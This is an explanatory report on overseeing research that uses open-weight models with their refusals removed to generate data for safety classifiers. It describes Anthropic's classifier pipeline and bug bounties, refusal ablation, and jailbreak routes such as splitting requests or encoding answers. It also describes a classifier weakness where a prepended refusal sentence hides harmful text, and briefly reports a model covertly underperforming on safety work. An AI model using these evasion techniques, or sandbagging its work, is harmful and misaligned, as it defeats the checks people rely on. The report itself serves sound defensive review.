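# Overseeing Safety Research That Uses AI Models With Their Refusals Removed

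## How safety classifiers are trained and why some projects remove a model's refusals

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, is a separate AI model that labels messages to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answers, as harmful or harmless. It backs up the chatbot's own refusal behaviour, which is a trained tendency to decline requests that seem harmful. Companies want this second layer because people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals.

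Training a classifier requires many examples of harmful text, and the models that could write them cheaply mostly refuse to. Some researchers therefore take an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and remove its refusals so that it will write the examples. A model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, by any method, is called a de-aligned model. Projects that use one are dual-use research, meaning that their purpose is good but someone could also use the results to cause serious harm.

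### What a classifier has to learn

An input classifier checks the user's message before the chatbot answers, and an output classifier checks the answer. Since most chatbots display their answers word by word, the output classifier has to score incomplete text and cut the answer off if the score climbs too high. Both classifiers can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive blocks a harmless exchange, such as a pupil's chemistry homework, and a false negative lets a harmful one through. Moving the threshold for blocking reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the classifier has to get better at telling harmful text from harmless text.

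A safety classifier learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by training on labelled examples. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, illustrates this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers. Recipes for mustard are fine and recipes for mustard gas are not, though the two requests are worded almost identically. A classifier needs many similarly worded examples, in different languages and with the request disguised in different ways, and it needs harmless examples as much as harmful ones.

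### One pipeline, step by step

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes how Anthropic produced those examples. Later systems have overtaken the one it describes, but they still build on its method of making data.

Training starts with a written policy, which the team calls a constitution, that describes in ordinary language the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. The constitution for chemical weapons has a harmful list, on subjects such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and a much longer harmless list that runs from cooking and cleaning products to school laboratory work. The harmless list also includes requests that are plainly bad but have nothing to do with chemistry, such as phishing scams and counterfeit money, because this classifier was meant to block only chemical weapons content. Adding data generated from the harmless list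 raised the classifier's robustness by more than 40%, although the training set already held a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text.

Next, a helpful-only model writes the examples. This is a developer's internal version of a model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. It writes queries for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless responses to them.

Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic, so a second language model checks the output and removes refusals. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering crucial. A refusal labeled "harmful" would train the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

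The fourth step, augmentation, creates more examples from those that remain. Software translates the examples, paraphrases them, changes the instructions around them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several of these changes. For the first version of the system, the team also had the helpful-only model invent new attacks. They stopped doing this in the later version because the supposedly benign examples it produced were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier.

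Finally, the team fine-tuned one language model to judge inputs and another to judge outputs. At each word fragment of a response, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once that estimate passes a set threshold. Both classifiers worked best when fine-tuned from a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. Starting from the helpful-only model, which lacks refusals, or from the ordinary safety-trained model gave worse results. The team therefore needed the helpful-only model to supply training data, but not as the starting point for the classifiers.

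### How well it held up

To test the first version, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Each received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that draws detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. The top prize was $15,000. A participant's result counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as the helpful-only model's answers.

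Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. When graders required the full detail of the helpful-only answers, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across several reports.

Two things make this result somewhat less impressive. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, and a system that refuses nearly half of all requests can more easily block harmful ones. The scoring was also loose. Many of the best reports reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or produced very long answers that scored points through length, so they exploited the grader more than they defeated the classifier.

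The second version, which was meant to be usable, had smaller classifiers, a longer list of what counts as harmless, and new thresholds. In automated tests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in a graduate-level benchmark, whose questions are the kind working chemists ask.

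Anthropic then opened the system to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions on chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues use a rough calculation to explain why imperfect blocking is still worth having. Suppose a weapon takes fifty steps, and each step succeeds 95% of the time with full detail but only 50% of the time with half the detail. An attacker as good as their best participant would get full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing all fifty then drops by about five orders of magnitude. They assume that the steps are independent and that nobody asks again after a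 failure, and they present the calculation only as an illustration.

### What has changed since 2025

By May 2025, Anthropic was moving its bug bounty participants on to testing the classifiers guarding Claude Opus 4, according to the company's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. A redesign followed in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traced the old system's main weakness to checking prompts and responses separately, so that the output classifier never received the prompt. Attackers could split a request into pieces scattered through harmless text, or have the chatbot answer in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt.

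The new system judges the question and answer together. Running the full check on all traffic would take too much computing power, so a linear probe screens it first. The probe is a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers it already computes while writing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. This adds roughly 1% to the computation required, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

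In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is a good result, but weak evidence that the new system is better, because at the old system's rate the same number of attempts would have found only three or four serious vulnerabilities. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues compare with the 0.38% figure from 2025. But when they rebuilt the older design for their own tests, it refused only 0.073%, so the improvement may be smaller than that comparison suggests.

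Classifiers still need harmful training data, meaning prompts and responses produced so that a classifier can learn to recognise them. Cunningham and colleagues generated theirs by the 2025 method, and the probe learns from the same data. Each policy change also requires new data. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, hands risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model instead of answering them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). At launch it did so with almost every biology question. Over the summer the company rewrote the constitution with advice from experts, made new training data to match and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology handovers by about 85% in the company's own tests.

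*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer layer of detection, in which Fable 5 assesses each of its own conversations right after responding. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic uses this self-assessment in addition to its classifiers.

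### Why outsiders turn to de-aligned models

Anthropic could build its pipeline because it had a helpful-only version of Claude. University groups and small companies don't have such a model, because developers keep them to themselves. With the strongest models, the reason is the risk of misuse. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected organisations, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it ran without safeguards.

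Outsiders can download base models, which have had no refusal training but are poor at writing what they are asked for, or instruction-tuned models, which are good at it but refuse harmful requests. A researcher who asks an instruction-tuned model for thousands of detailed harmful answers will not get all of them, and the gaps will probably be largest where the content is worst and the classifier most needs examples. The model will also refuse to write some of the examples labeled "harmless", because a chemical-weapons classifier has to learn not to flag other kinds of harmful content, such as phishing scams.

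Anthropic had a mild form of this problem in its own public test, where it used Claude to grade submissions. Claude refused to grade about 1% of them overall and 10% on one question. The refusals had little effect on the results, because only 0.26% of submissions would have come out differently on a second run. Refusals at that rate or higher would do more damage to a project that exists to produce harmful text. There are other ways to get such text, but a de-aligned model is the closest substitute for what Anthropic had, and many are already in circulation.

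One common way to remove a model's refusals is refusal ablation, often called abliteration, which edits the model's parameters without retraining it. The method relies on the finding that refusal depends largely on a narrow internal signal, a pattern of activity that is strong when the model is about to decline and weak otherwise. Suppressing that signal tends to make the model answer harmful requests like any others, with most of its knowledge and fluency intact. Anthropic's probes rely on a related pattern, which Anthropic describes as activity inside Claude that amounts to "this seems harmful" and appears before any answer does. The probes only read that pattern, and it may not be the same signal that triggers refusal.

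Safety testing is another legitimate reason to work with models whose refusals have been removed. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for worst-case testing of open-weight models before release, including deliberately retraining them for harm. The rationale is that anyone who downloads a model can switch off the filters around it and alter the model itself, so testing it with its safeguards intact reveals little about what a determined user will end up with. Such tests are still uncommon. Testers have to weaken the model's safeguards because they are studying the weakened model, whereas a classifier project needs only the text and might get it elsewhere.

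### Three things to review separately

A classifier project of this kind produces a model with its refusals removed, harmful training data and a finished classifier. These carry different amounts of added risk, meaning harm the project makes possible beyond what public models and information already allow. Proposals tend to present them as one package and emphasize the classifier.

The de-aligned model has the widest range of uses, because it will answer questions from anyone who has a copy, including questions unrelated to the project. A team that only wants examples of fraud still ends up with a model that will attempt answers about explosives. How much this matters depends on how capable the model is and on what people can already download.

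The data, by contrast, is finite, so a reviewer can read it or at least sample it. Its danger depends on the subject and on whether the answers are correct and detailed enough to act on. Harmful questions usually reveal much less than their answers do. Jailbreak prompts produced during augmentation are a separate concern because they may work against other companies' chatbots. Sharma and colleagues published their chemical-weapons constitution but left out some details of the method for security reasons.

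The finished classifier normally outputs a label or a score, which makes it by far the safest of the three to share. It is still somewhat useful to an attacker, who can test prompts repeatedly against a private copy without anyone noticing. Anthropic said quick feedback from the automatic grader was one reason its 2025 public test was easier to beat than a real deployment would be.

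## Deciding whether a project needs a de-aligned model

A reviewer should first ask what training text the classifier needs that the team cannot get without removing a model's refusals. A team may explain well why its classifier would be useful and still have no answer to this question. The answer depends largely on whether the classifier will read prompts or responses, because ordinary models are more likely to refuse to write harmful responses than harmful prompts.

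### Does the classifier need harmful responses?

An input classifier reads only prompts, so a team building one doesn't need harmful answers. Astroware AI built *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) this way, as a pair of open-weight classifiers modelled on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Its dataset has 1,259,451 prompts, of which 440,545 are harmful. Another 602,769 are harmless but deliberately similar to the harmful ones, such as a question about how investigators detect arson paired with a request for help committing it. The remaining 216,137 are everyday requests. Words like "malware" appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, so the classifier can't do well by reacting to vocabulary alone.

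The smaller version averaged an F1 score of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, higher than open classifiers up to thirty times its size. F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of flagged items that are harmful, and a perfect score is 100 (or 1 on a scale from 0 to 1). The classifier missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones.

A prompt classifier cannot tell whether the chatbot gave a harmful answer. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent 6,000 prompts to seven ordinary open-weight models and labelled 41,944 of the resulting prompt-response pairs. The prompt and response labels matched in only 50.46% of pairs, barely better than chance. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, yet only 8.5% drew a harmful response from any of the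 seven models. Part of this gap arises because, in two of the four collections that supplied the prompts, "malicious" meant an attempt to override the model's instructions, which isn't the same as asking for something harmful.

The same team fine-tuned five existing classifiers on these pairs, then tested them with the response shown and with it hidden. For four of them, showing the response raised the share of correct alarms from 46–49% to 58–64%. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, was almost useless without the response but the best of the five with it, at an F1 of 0.807. The test favours showing the response, because Mishra and colleagues trained all five classifiers with responses and none on prompts alone. HaloGuard did well on prompts alone, but its benchmarks grade only prompts, so they don't show how often the chatbot would have answered harmfully.

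A team that wants to screen incoming requests probably needs only prompts, so the case for a de-aligned model is weak. A team building an output classifier does need harmful responses, but it can get some from models with their refusals intact. The seven models in this experiment produced 1,535 harmful responses, a rate of 3.66%. At that rate, 30,000 harmful responses would take more than 800,000 attempts, which is wasteful but possible with small models.

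### Where else harmful text can come from

The table compares the main options, with an ablated model, one whose refusals someone has edited out, in the last row.

| Source | Quality of the data | Cost | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | Good for input classifiers, insufficient for output classifiers | Low to moderate | Low, since questions reveal less than answers |
| Existing datasets | Often partly checked by people, but labelled under someone else's policy | Low | Little new, since the text is already available |
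| Human-written examples | Most varied | High | Writers and annotators must handle disturbing material |
| Ordinary models, prompted | Uneven, with gaps where the models refuse | Low | Low |
| Base models | Harmful enough for broad categories, but hard to steer | Moderate, mostly for filtering | No new de-aligned model |
| Generators fine-tuned to be harmful | Easy to steer, including by severity | Moderate to high | Creates a de-aligned model |
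| A developer's helpful-only model | Follows detailed instructions well | Depends on the developer | Low if the developer keeps the model |
| An ablated model | Rarely refuses, but can be repetitive | Low | The team holds a de-aligned model |

Existing datasets are the obvious place to start. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier trained on WildGuardTrain, a public collection of labelled prompts and responses. The team used GPT-4.1 only to add labels for harm type and jailbreak strategy, so it produced no new harmful text. Public collections reflect their creators' policies, so a team with a narrow policy may find very little that fits. Some companies also sell harmful data made to order. The proposal should name the public collections the team checked and list the topics missing from them.

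Human-written examples cost the most. In *ToxiLab*, Hui, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimate that labelling data at the required scale costs millions. But human-written examples are also more varied, as Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) found in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* when they tried to replace human writers with de-aligned models. They suppressed refusals in five open-weight models, had the models rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones, and used the pairs to train a detoxification model, which turns toxic sentences into polite ones.

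Training on human-written toxic sentences gave a combined quality score of 0.481. Training on the models' versions of the same material gave 0.428 to 0.459, which is 5–11% lower. When the models started from negative reviews instead, the score was a quarter to a third lower than with the human-written sentences, though probably partly because reviews are unlike the test sentences. Pletenev and colleagues blame repetition. The human writers used 390 different insults, while the models used between 293 and 386, and one model used a single swear word more than 15,000 times.

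Detoxification is a different task from classification, and a wide range of insults matters less for a classifier that detects weapons instructions. There is also evidence that synthetic text can be good enough. *ToxiGAN* (2026) presents a purpose-built generator of toxic text, guided by a language model, for cases where labelled examples are scarce. Adding the generator's output to the training data often worked as well as, and in many cases better than, adding real labelled examples. Even so, a team shouldn't assume that a model with its refusals removed will write varied text.

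### Prompting ordinary models

Hui and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of open models as writers of harmful text. They prompted six model families for text about political figures and for hate speech, then counted how much of the output was valid. Every model succeeded at least half the time with text about political figures. For hate speech, Mistral and Vicuna succeeded at least 85% of the time, Falcon at most 30%, and Llama and Bloom at most 10%, while Gemma always refused. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. How often models comply probably still varies a great deal by topic and by model, so a team that has tried one model on one topic hasn't shown that prompting fails.

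They then fine-tuned Mistral on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual text, and trained small classifiers on the text it generated before and after fine-tuning. The classifier's F1 rose from 0.534 to 0.835 for sexual content, from 0.608 to 0.672 for hate speech, and only from 0.700 to 0.713 for violence. It fell slightly for self-harm, which the mixture did not include. Fine-tuning on hate speech alone gave worse results than prompting the original model. A project that covers several kinds of harm may therefore need a specially trained generator for only one of them, and a reviewer can ask for a justification for each.

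Prompted text has other defects. Up to 13% of the harmful entries were duplicates, compared with at most 5% of the harmless ones, and Hui and colleagues describe much of the output as blunt and formulaic. *ToxiGAN* reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 often avoided explicitly toxic text even with prompts designed to draw it out. Open refusals are easy to count, but OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. That is a reason to check an aligned assistant's output before relying on it here.

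### Base models and fine-tuned generators

Base models have the best track record among the alternatives. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of classifiers trained on more than 1.19 million samples, 58.8% of them responses. The team found that its safety-trained models rarely produced unsafe responses, so it used base models to write them, including one with 72 billion parameters. The report doesn't give the number of responses that came from base models. The 4-billion-parameter classifier averaged an F1 of 83.7 on English response benchmarks, against 79.9 for the best earlier open classifier in the comparison. That average uses the better of two settings on each benchmark, which inflates it somewhat, but the smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, also scored higher than the earlier classifier.

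This is strong evidence that a general-purpose output classifier doesn't require a de-aligned model, but weaker evidence that a specialised one doesn't. Qwen3Guard's categories are broad (such as violence, self-harm and privacy), and a base model that can write a plausible violent passage may not produce a coherent technical answer on demand. Base models can also refuse requests. *MLLMEraser* (2025) gives an example in which a 7-billion-parameter base model declined to write a fake product review, although it had received no dedicated safety training.

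Fine-tuning gives a team much finer control. For *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) wanted a classifier that could grade the harmfulness of a response, from general discussion of a harmful subject at level 1 to actionable instructions at level 4. Prompting and jailbreaks gave them too little control over severity, so they had chat models rewrite harmful answers at each level. Human annotators kept the answers that fitted the level, between 273 and 502 for each. The team fine-tuned a separate group of generators on part of each set, then used them to write more responses at that level.

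The finished training set has 54,897 examples, of which 35,575 are prompts mostly taken or adapted from existing collections, 16,722 are for classifying responses, and 2,600 are for grading severity. The resulting classifier beat the best public models by 4.3%. Yin and colleagues also found that existing classifiers' confidence was only weakly related to a response's severity, which supports their case for graded examples.

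A fine-tuned generator is also a de-aligned model by this report's definition, even if a proposal presents it as a safer alternative to an ablated model. The level 4 generator is trained specifically to give actionable help. A team that needs mild and moderate examples could leave that generator out and look for severe examples in existing data.

Finally, a team can ask a developer for help. The developer could run the team's prompts on its helpful-only model, filter the output and send back only the text, without handing over the model. But the team would depend on the developer's goodwill, and a developer may not want to supply material for a classifier that competes with its own.

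### Projects that did use de-aligned models

Several teams have used de-aligned models, which they usually call "uncensored", "unaligned" or "abliterated". The largest case documented here is *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow. Its training data are entirely synthetic and contain 327,714 samples, of which 131,196 are unsafe. The team generated the unsafe content with an ordinary open-weight model and uncensored models it had developed internally.

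Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) needed much less from a de-aligned model for *UniGuard*. They had a model recast 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as longer conversations and as logs of AI agents at work, so that a classifier would recognise the same harm in different formats. They explain in their ethics statement that they used an uncensored model to avoid refusals. The classifier's average F1 rose by 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. Since the underlying cases were already public, the de-aligned model mostly added new settings for known harms, and an ordinary model might be able to do this for many of the cases.

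De-aligned models also help test other safety tools. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for methods that judge how harmful a response is, pairs each harmful prompt with four harmful responses. Two come from unaligned models and two from jailbroken safety-trained models. Mixing sources makes it harder for a tool to score well by recognising one model's style.

An appendix to *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest use of an ablated model. Chen and colleagues trained a harmfulness probe, which reads a model's internal activity as Anthropic's probes do, on 8,797 samples, of which 3,780 counted as harmful. Some of the samples were answers that an ablated model with 8 billion parameters wrote to jailbreak questions. The probe classified 91.12% of its test samples correctly, but the paper gives no figure for a probe trained without the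 ablated model's answers, so it isn't clear how much they helped. A proposal that cites this result as a precedent shows that the method is feasible, but not that it is necessary.

### Checking that the text is really harmful

Removing a model's refusals does not guarantee harmful output. As with Anthropic's helpful-only model, some answers will be refusals or off topic, and others may be too vague to help anyone. Labelling every answer "harmful" therefore produces wrong labels, known as label noise.

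Checking the answers can eliminate much of the data. *The Safety Reminder* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text, used a weakly aligned model to answer 100 jailbreak prompts from each category of an existing benchmark. A safety classifier then removed the harmless answers, which left 227 samples in total. The *AprielGuard* team also had to remove refusals and safe answers, using a second language model and keyword checks, even though some of its generators were uncensored.

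Automatic checks also make mistakes. For Qwen3Guard, several models voted on each label. The votes matched human labels with an F1 above 0.9, but the Qwen Team still reports noise in the data and added a round in which models trained on one half of the data corrected the labels in the other. HaloGuard's developers found that a model asked to translate a prompt into Swahili had refused in Swahili. Their English keyword filter missed the refusal, so it went into the data labelled as a harmless prompt. In BingoGuard's training set, each response's severity label is based on which generator wrote it, with no further human check.

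Human annotators also disagree about which responses are harmful. Mishra and colleagues had two annotators label the same 1,050 responses, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. A team should therefore have at least two people independently label a random sample, and report how often they agreed with each other and with the automatic labels. If judging the dangerous details requires expert knowledge, at least one of them should have it.

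### The refusal-phrase shortcut

Teams building a dataset of harmless and harmful responses often get the harmless ones from safety-trained models, which refuse, and the harmful ones from unaligned models, which don't. Even if the labels are correct, a classifier trained on this data can learn that a refusal phrase means the response is safe.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, looked for this pattern in two widely used training datasets. In WildGuardMix, none of the 10,651 refusals to harmful prompts is labelled "harmful". In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are. Yet a response can open with an apology and then give the dangerous information.

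To test whether classifiers had learned the shortcut, the team took responses that people had labelled harmful and added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" at the start. They tried three such sentences on each response and counted a failure if any changed the classifier's verdict from harmful to harmless. WildGuard, trained on the first dataset, failed on 37.72% of the harmful responses. Irrelevant sentences, such as one about the capital of France, changed its verdict on only 0.71%. Two classifiers trained on GR-Train failed on 21.71% and 15.96%. The effect also appeared when the added sentence came in the middle or at the end, and smaller classifiers were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

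Two classifiers trained on another dataset, Aegis2, failed on only about 5%, close to their failure rate with irrelevant sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 extra safe responses that explain the danger, offer other help or steer the conversation elsewhere, rather than only refusing. This fits the idea that the training data cause the problem, though the classifiers also differ in other ways. Feng and colleagues also cut the average failure rate across seven classifiers from 16.39% to 3.44% without retraining, by suppressing a small number of internal components.

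A project with a de-aligned model is especially exposed to this. Its harmful examples come from a model that almost never writes a refusal phrase, and a keyword filter meant to reduce label noise may delete the few examples that contain one. The probe that Chen and colleagues trained has a similar imbalance, since they labelled every refusal of a harmful question as harmless. The team can correct the imbalance with little work by adding refusal phrases to some harmful examples and including harmless responses that don't refuse. It should then run Feng and colleagues' test on its finished classifier.

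### When a de-aligned model is justified

None of these projects supplies a ready-made threshold, but together they suggest what a team should be able to show:

- **The classifier needs the text.** It has to judge responses, or the team has found that ordinary models won't write the prompts it needs.
- **Existing data fall short.** The team has named the collections it checked and the topics they don't cover.
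- **Safer generators have failed in a trial.** The team has tried a base model and more than one ordinary model, and reports how many usable examples each produced per thousand attempts, topic by topic.
- **No developer will provide the text.** The team has asked at least one developer with a helpful-only model. A refusal, or no reply within a few weeks, should be enough, since a small group can't force an answer.
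- **The text improves the classifier.** The team compares classifiers trained with and without it, on test examples from a different source and preferably written by people.

The last of these can't be shown without using a de-aligned model, so a reviewer can approve a small first batch on one of the milder topics and make approval of the rest depend on the result. If the extra text doesn't help there, the team should have to explain why it would help on a more dangerous topic.

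The need should also limit the project's scope. A team that lacks examples in two categories has a case for generating text in those two, but not in all eleven or sixteen categories of its policy. It should use the least capable model that does the job, which may be small. In the experiments by Pletenev and colleagues, one of the 8-billion-parameter models produced the most useful text from the main set of sentences, slightly ahead of models four and nine times its size. A classifier has to recognise an attempt at dangerous instructions whether or not the instructions would work, so the examples may not need to be technically correct.

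Few projects on insults, hate speech or common fraud should pass this test, because public data, base models and prompting will often be enough. The case for a de-aligned model is stronger for output classifiers in narrow technical fields, where public examples are scarce and ordinary models refuse most consistently. A de-aligned model's answers could also do the most damage in those fields, so a project that passes still needs a separate estimate of the risk it adds.

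## Estimating how much risk a project adds when such models are already widespread

Some projects that need a de-aligned model add almost no risk by using one, and others add a great deal. A reviewer can estimate the added risk with a short formula:

**Added risk = P × (H₁ − H₀)**

- **P** is the chance that something the project makes escapes, or that someone misuses it.
- **H₁** is the harm to expect if that happens.
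- **H₀** is the harm to expect anyway, given what people can already download, look up or ask a public chatbot.

P covers theft, accidental leaks and misuse by people on the team. It rises with the number of people and machines that have a copy, and with how long they keep it. Publishing something raises P to 1, so the estimate depends only on the part in brackets.

H₁ and H₀ are averages over all possible outcomes rather than worst cases. Most people who obtained a leaked model would do nothing harmful with it, but a few might cause a lot of harm. Both figures have to cover the same kind of harm over the same period. A reviewer should estimate each kind of harm separately, because a model that adds nothing to the public supply of insults may still add to the supply of working malware. The model, the training data and the finished classifier also need separate estimates.

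### Earlier work on marginal risk

The subtraction comes from the debate over open-weight models, where researchers call the difference "marginal risk". *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, credits an earlier policy brief with urging people to think in these terms. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a method with six steps:

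1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The second and third steps give H₀, and the fourth and fifth give the difference. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against this list of steps and found six incomplete. Their method has no equivalent of P because it deals with models that anyone can already download. A project that keeps its model on its own machines needs to include P.

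The method gives very different results for different harms. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake intimate images of real people.

These estimates go out of date. The low estimate for software vulnerabilities depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By May 2026 the most advanced closed models were starting to write code that exploits the vulnerabilities they find, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Kapoor and colleagues also cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people little more access to information about biological attacks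 than the internet did. A year later Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that the company could not rule out the model significantly helping people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. A reviewer therefore needs a current baseline, and should check it again if the project runs for more than a few months.

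### How many de-aligned models are already public

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, has the most recent count of these models. The team searched the main public host for open-weight models using 55 keywords, some in Chinese or Japanese, and also collected everything posted by 15 prolific producers. This produced 17,727 repositories (pages that each hold a model or a dataset). GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30% as false hits.

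Of the 12,360 repositories that remained, 3,471 held original de-aligned models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Another 8,164 held repackaged copies of such models, usually compressed to run on ordinary computers. The rest were 178 datasets and 547 models made by merging others.

Producers posted about 89 original models a month for 22 months. In November 2025, an automated tool appeared that reduced the work to a single command, and over the next four and a half months producers posted an average of about 338 a month. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. The other 46% comes to roughly 155 a month, which is well above 89, so the tool probably explains most of the increase but not all of it. This estimate is approximate because about a fifth of the originals have no information about how they were made.

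The copies make the supply hard to reduce. Just three accounts made 52% of them. One of those accounts is no longer on the host, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models still exist elsewhere.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a much higher total with a different method in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They collected 17,104 models and recorded which other models and datasets each one derived from. They trained a classifier to use these links, so it could recognise a model trained on a known toxic dataset even if the model's description didn't mention safety. By July 2025 they had identified 11,598 "uncensored" models this way. Only 16.5% of these carried the host's warning that they were not for all audiences.

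*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) profiled 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, collected by keyword up to September 2025. These were less than half a percent of the more than two million models on the host at the time. Counting only models made by refusal ablation, NPR reported that the host listed over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

| Source | What it counted | Data up to | Total | Copies |
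|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Models whose makers deliberately removed the refusals | March 2026 | 3,471 | Counted separately (8,164) |
| Lin and colleagues | Any model without proper safeguards | July 2025 | 11,598 | Included, about 75% of the total |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories that matched a list of keywords | September 2025 | 8,608 | Included |
| NPR | Models listed as ablated | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Probably included |

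### Why the counts differ

Copies account for much of the gap between the totals. Lin and colleagues found that 8,647 of their 11,598 models were compressed versions of other models. They classed only 548 as ablated because they counted compressed copies of ablated models as compressed instead. The difference between their 548 and NPR's 6,000 therefore doesn't measure growth over the ten months between the two counts.

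Counts of these models also depend on the definition used. Lin and colleagues included base models, which never had refusals to remove. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is a base model. 10a Labs counted a model as an original only if someone had intentionally changed its safety behaviour.

Keyword searches for models with their refusals removed miss some and wrongly include others. Sokhansanj's list includes "roleplay" and "unlock", which also match models made for fiction or games, and the study kept ambiguous cases. Lin and colleagues tested keyword matching on models they had already labelled, half with safeguards and half without. It classified only 74% correctly, compared with nearly 99% for their own method.

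Automated labelling also introduces errors. 10a Labs relied on a single pass by GPT-5, with no human check and no measurement of the labels' accuracy. Lin and colleagues checked a sample of 84 models and judged all of them uncensored, but these models answered only 69% of a set of harmful prompts on average, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. In Sokhansanj's test of 50 unsafe prompts, 20 modified models complied 80.0% of the time, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Many models with "uncensored" in the name still refuse some requests.

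The total is therefore a few thousand distinct de-aligned models and perhaps two or three times as many copies. A more exact total would rarely change a decision, because a reviewer needs to know whether a model equivalent to the project's is public.

### What the counts do not show about harm

These figures measure availability, which is only one part of H₀. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across the whole collection, compared with 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single popular ordinary model. The host counts downloads rather than people, and one user who runs a model on temporary cloud machines may download it again each time. Sokhansanj could get no download figures for about a tenth of the repositories.

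Even an accurate count of users would not show what they did with the models. To cause harm, a person has to ask for something dangerous, get a correct answer, act on it and succeed. The models run on people's own computers, so nobody else can observe even the first step. NPR found only anecdotes, such as a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 posts about uncensored models, most of which advertised services built on them.

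Applications give somewhat better evidence of what people want the models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended de-aligned models. GPT-5 classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for uses such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

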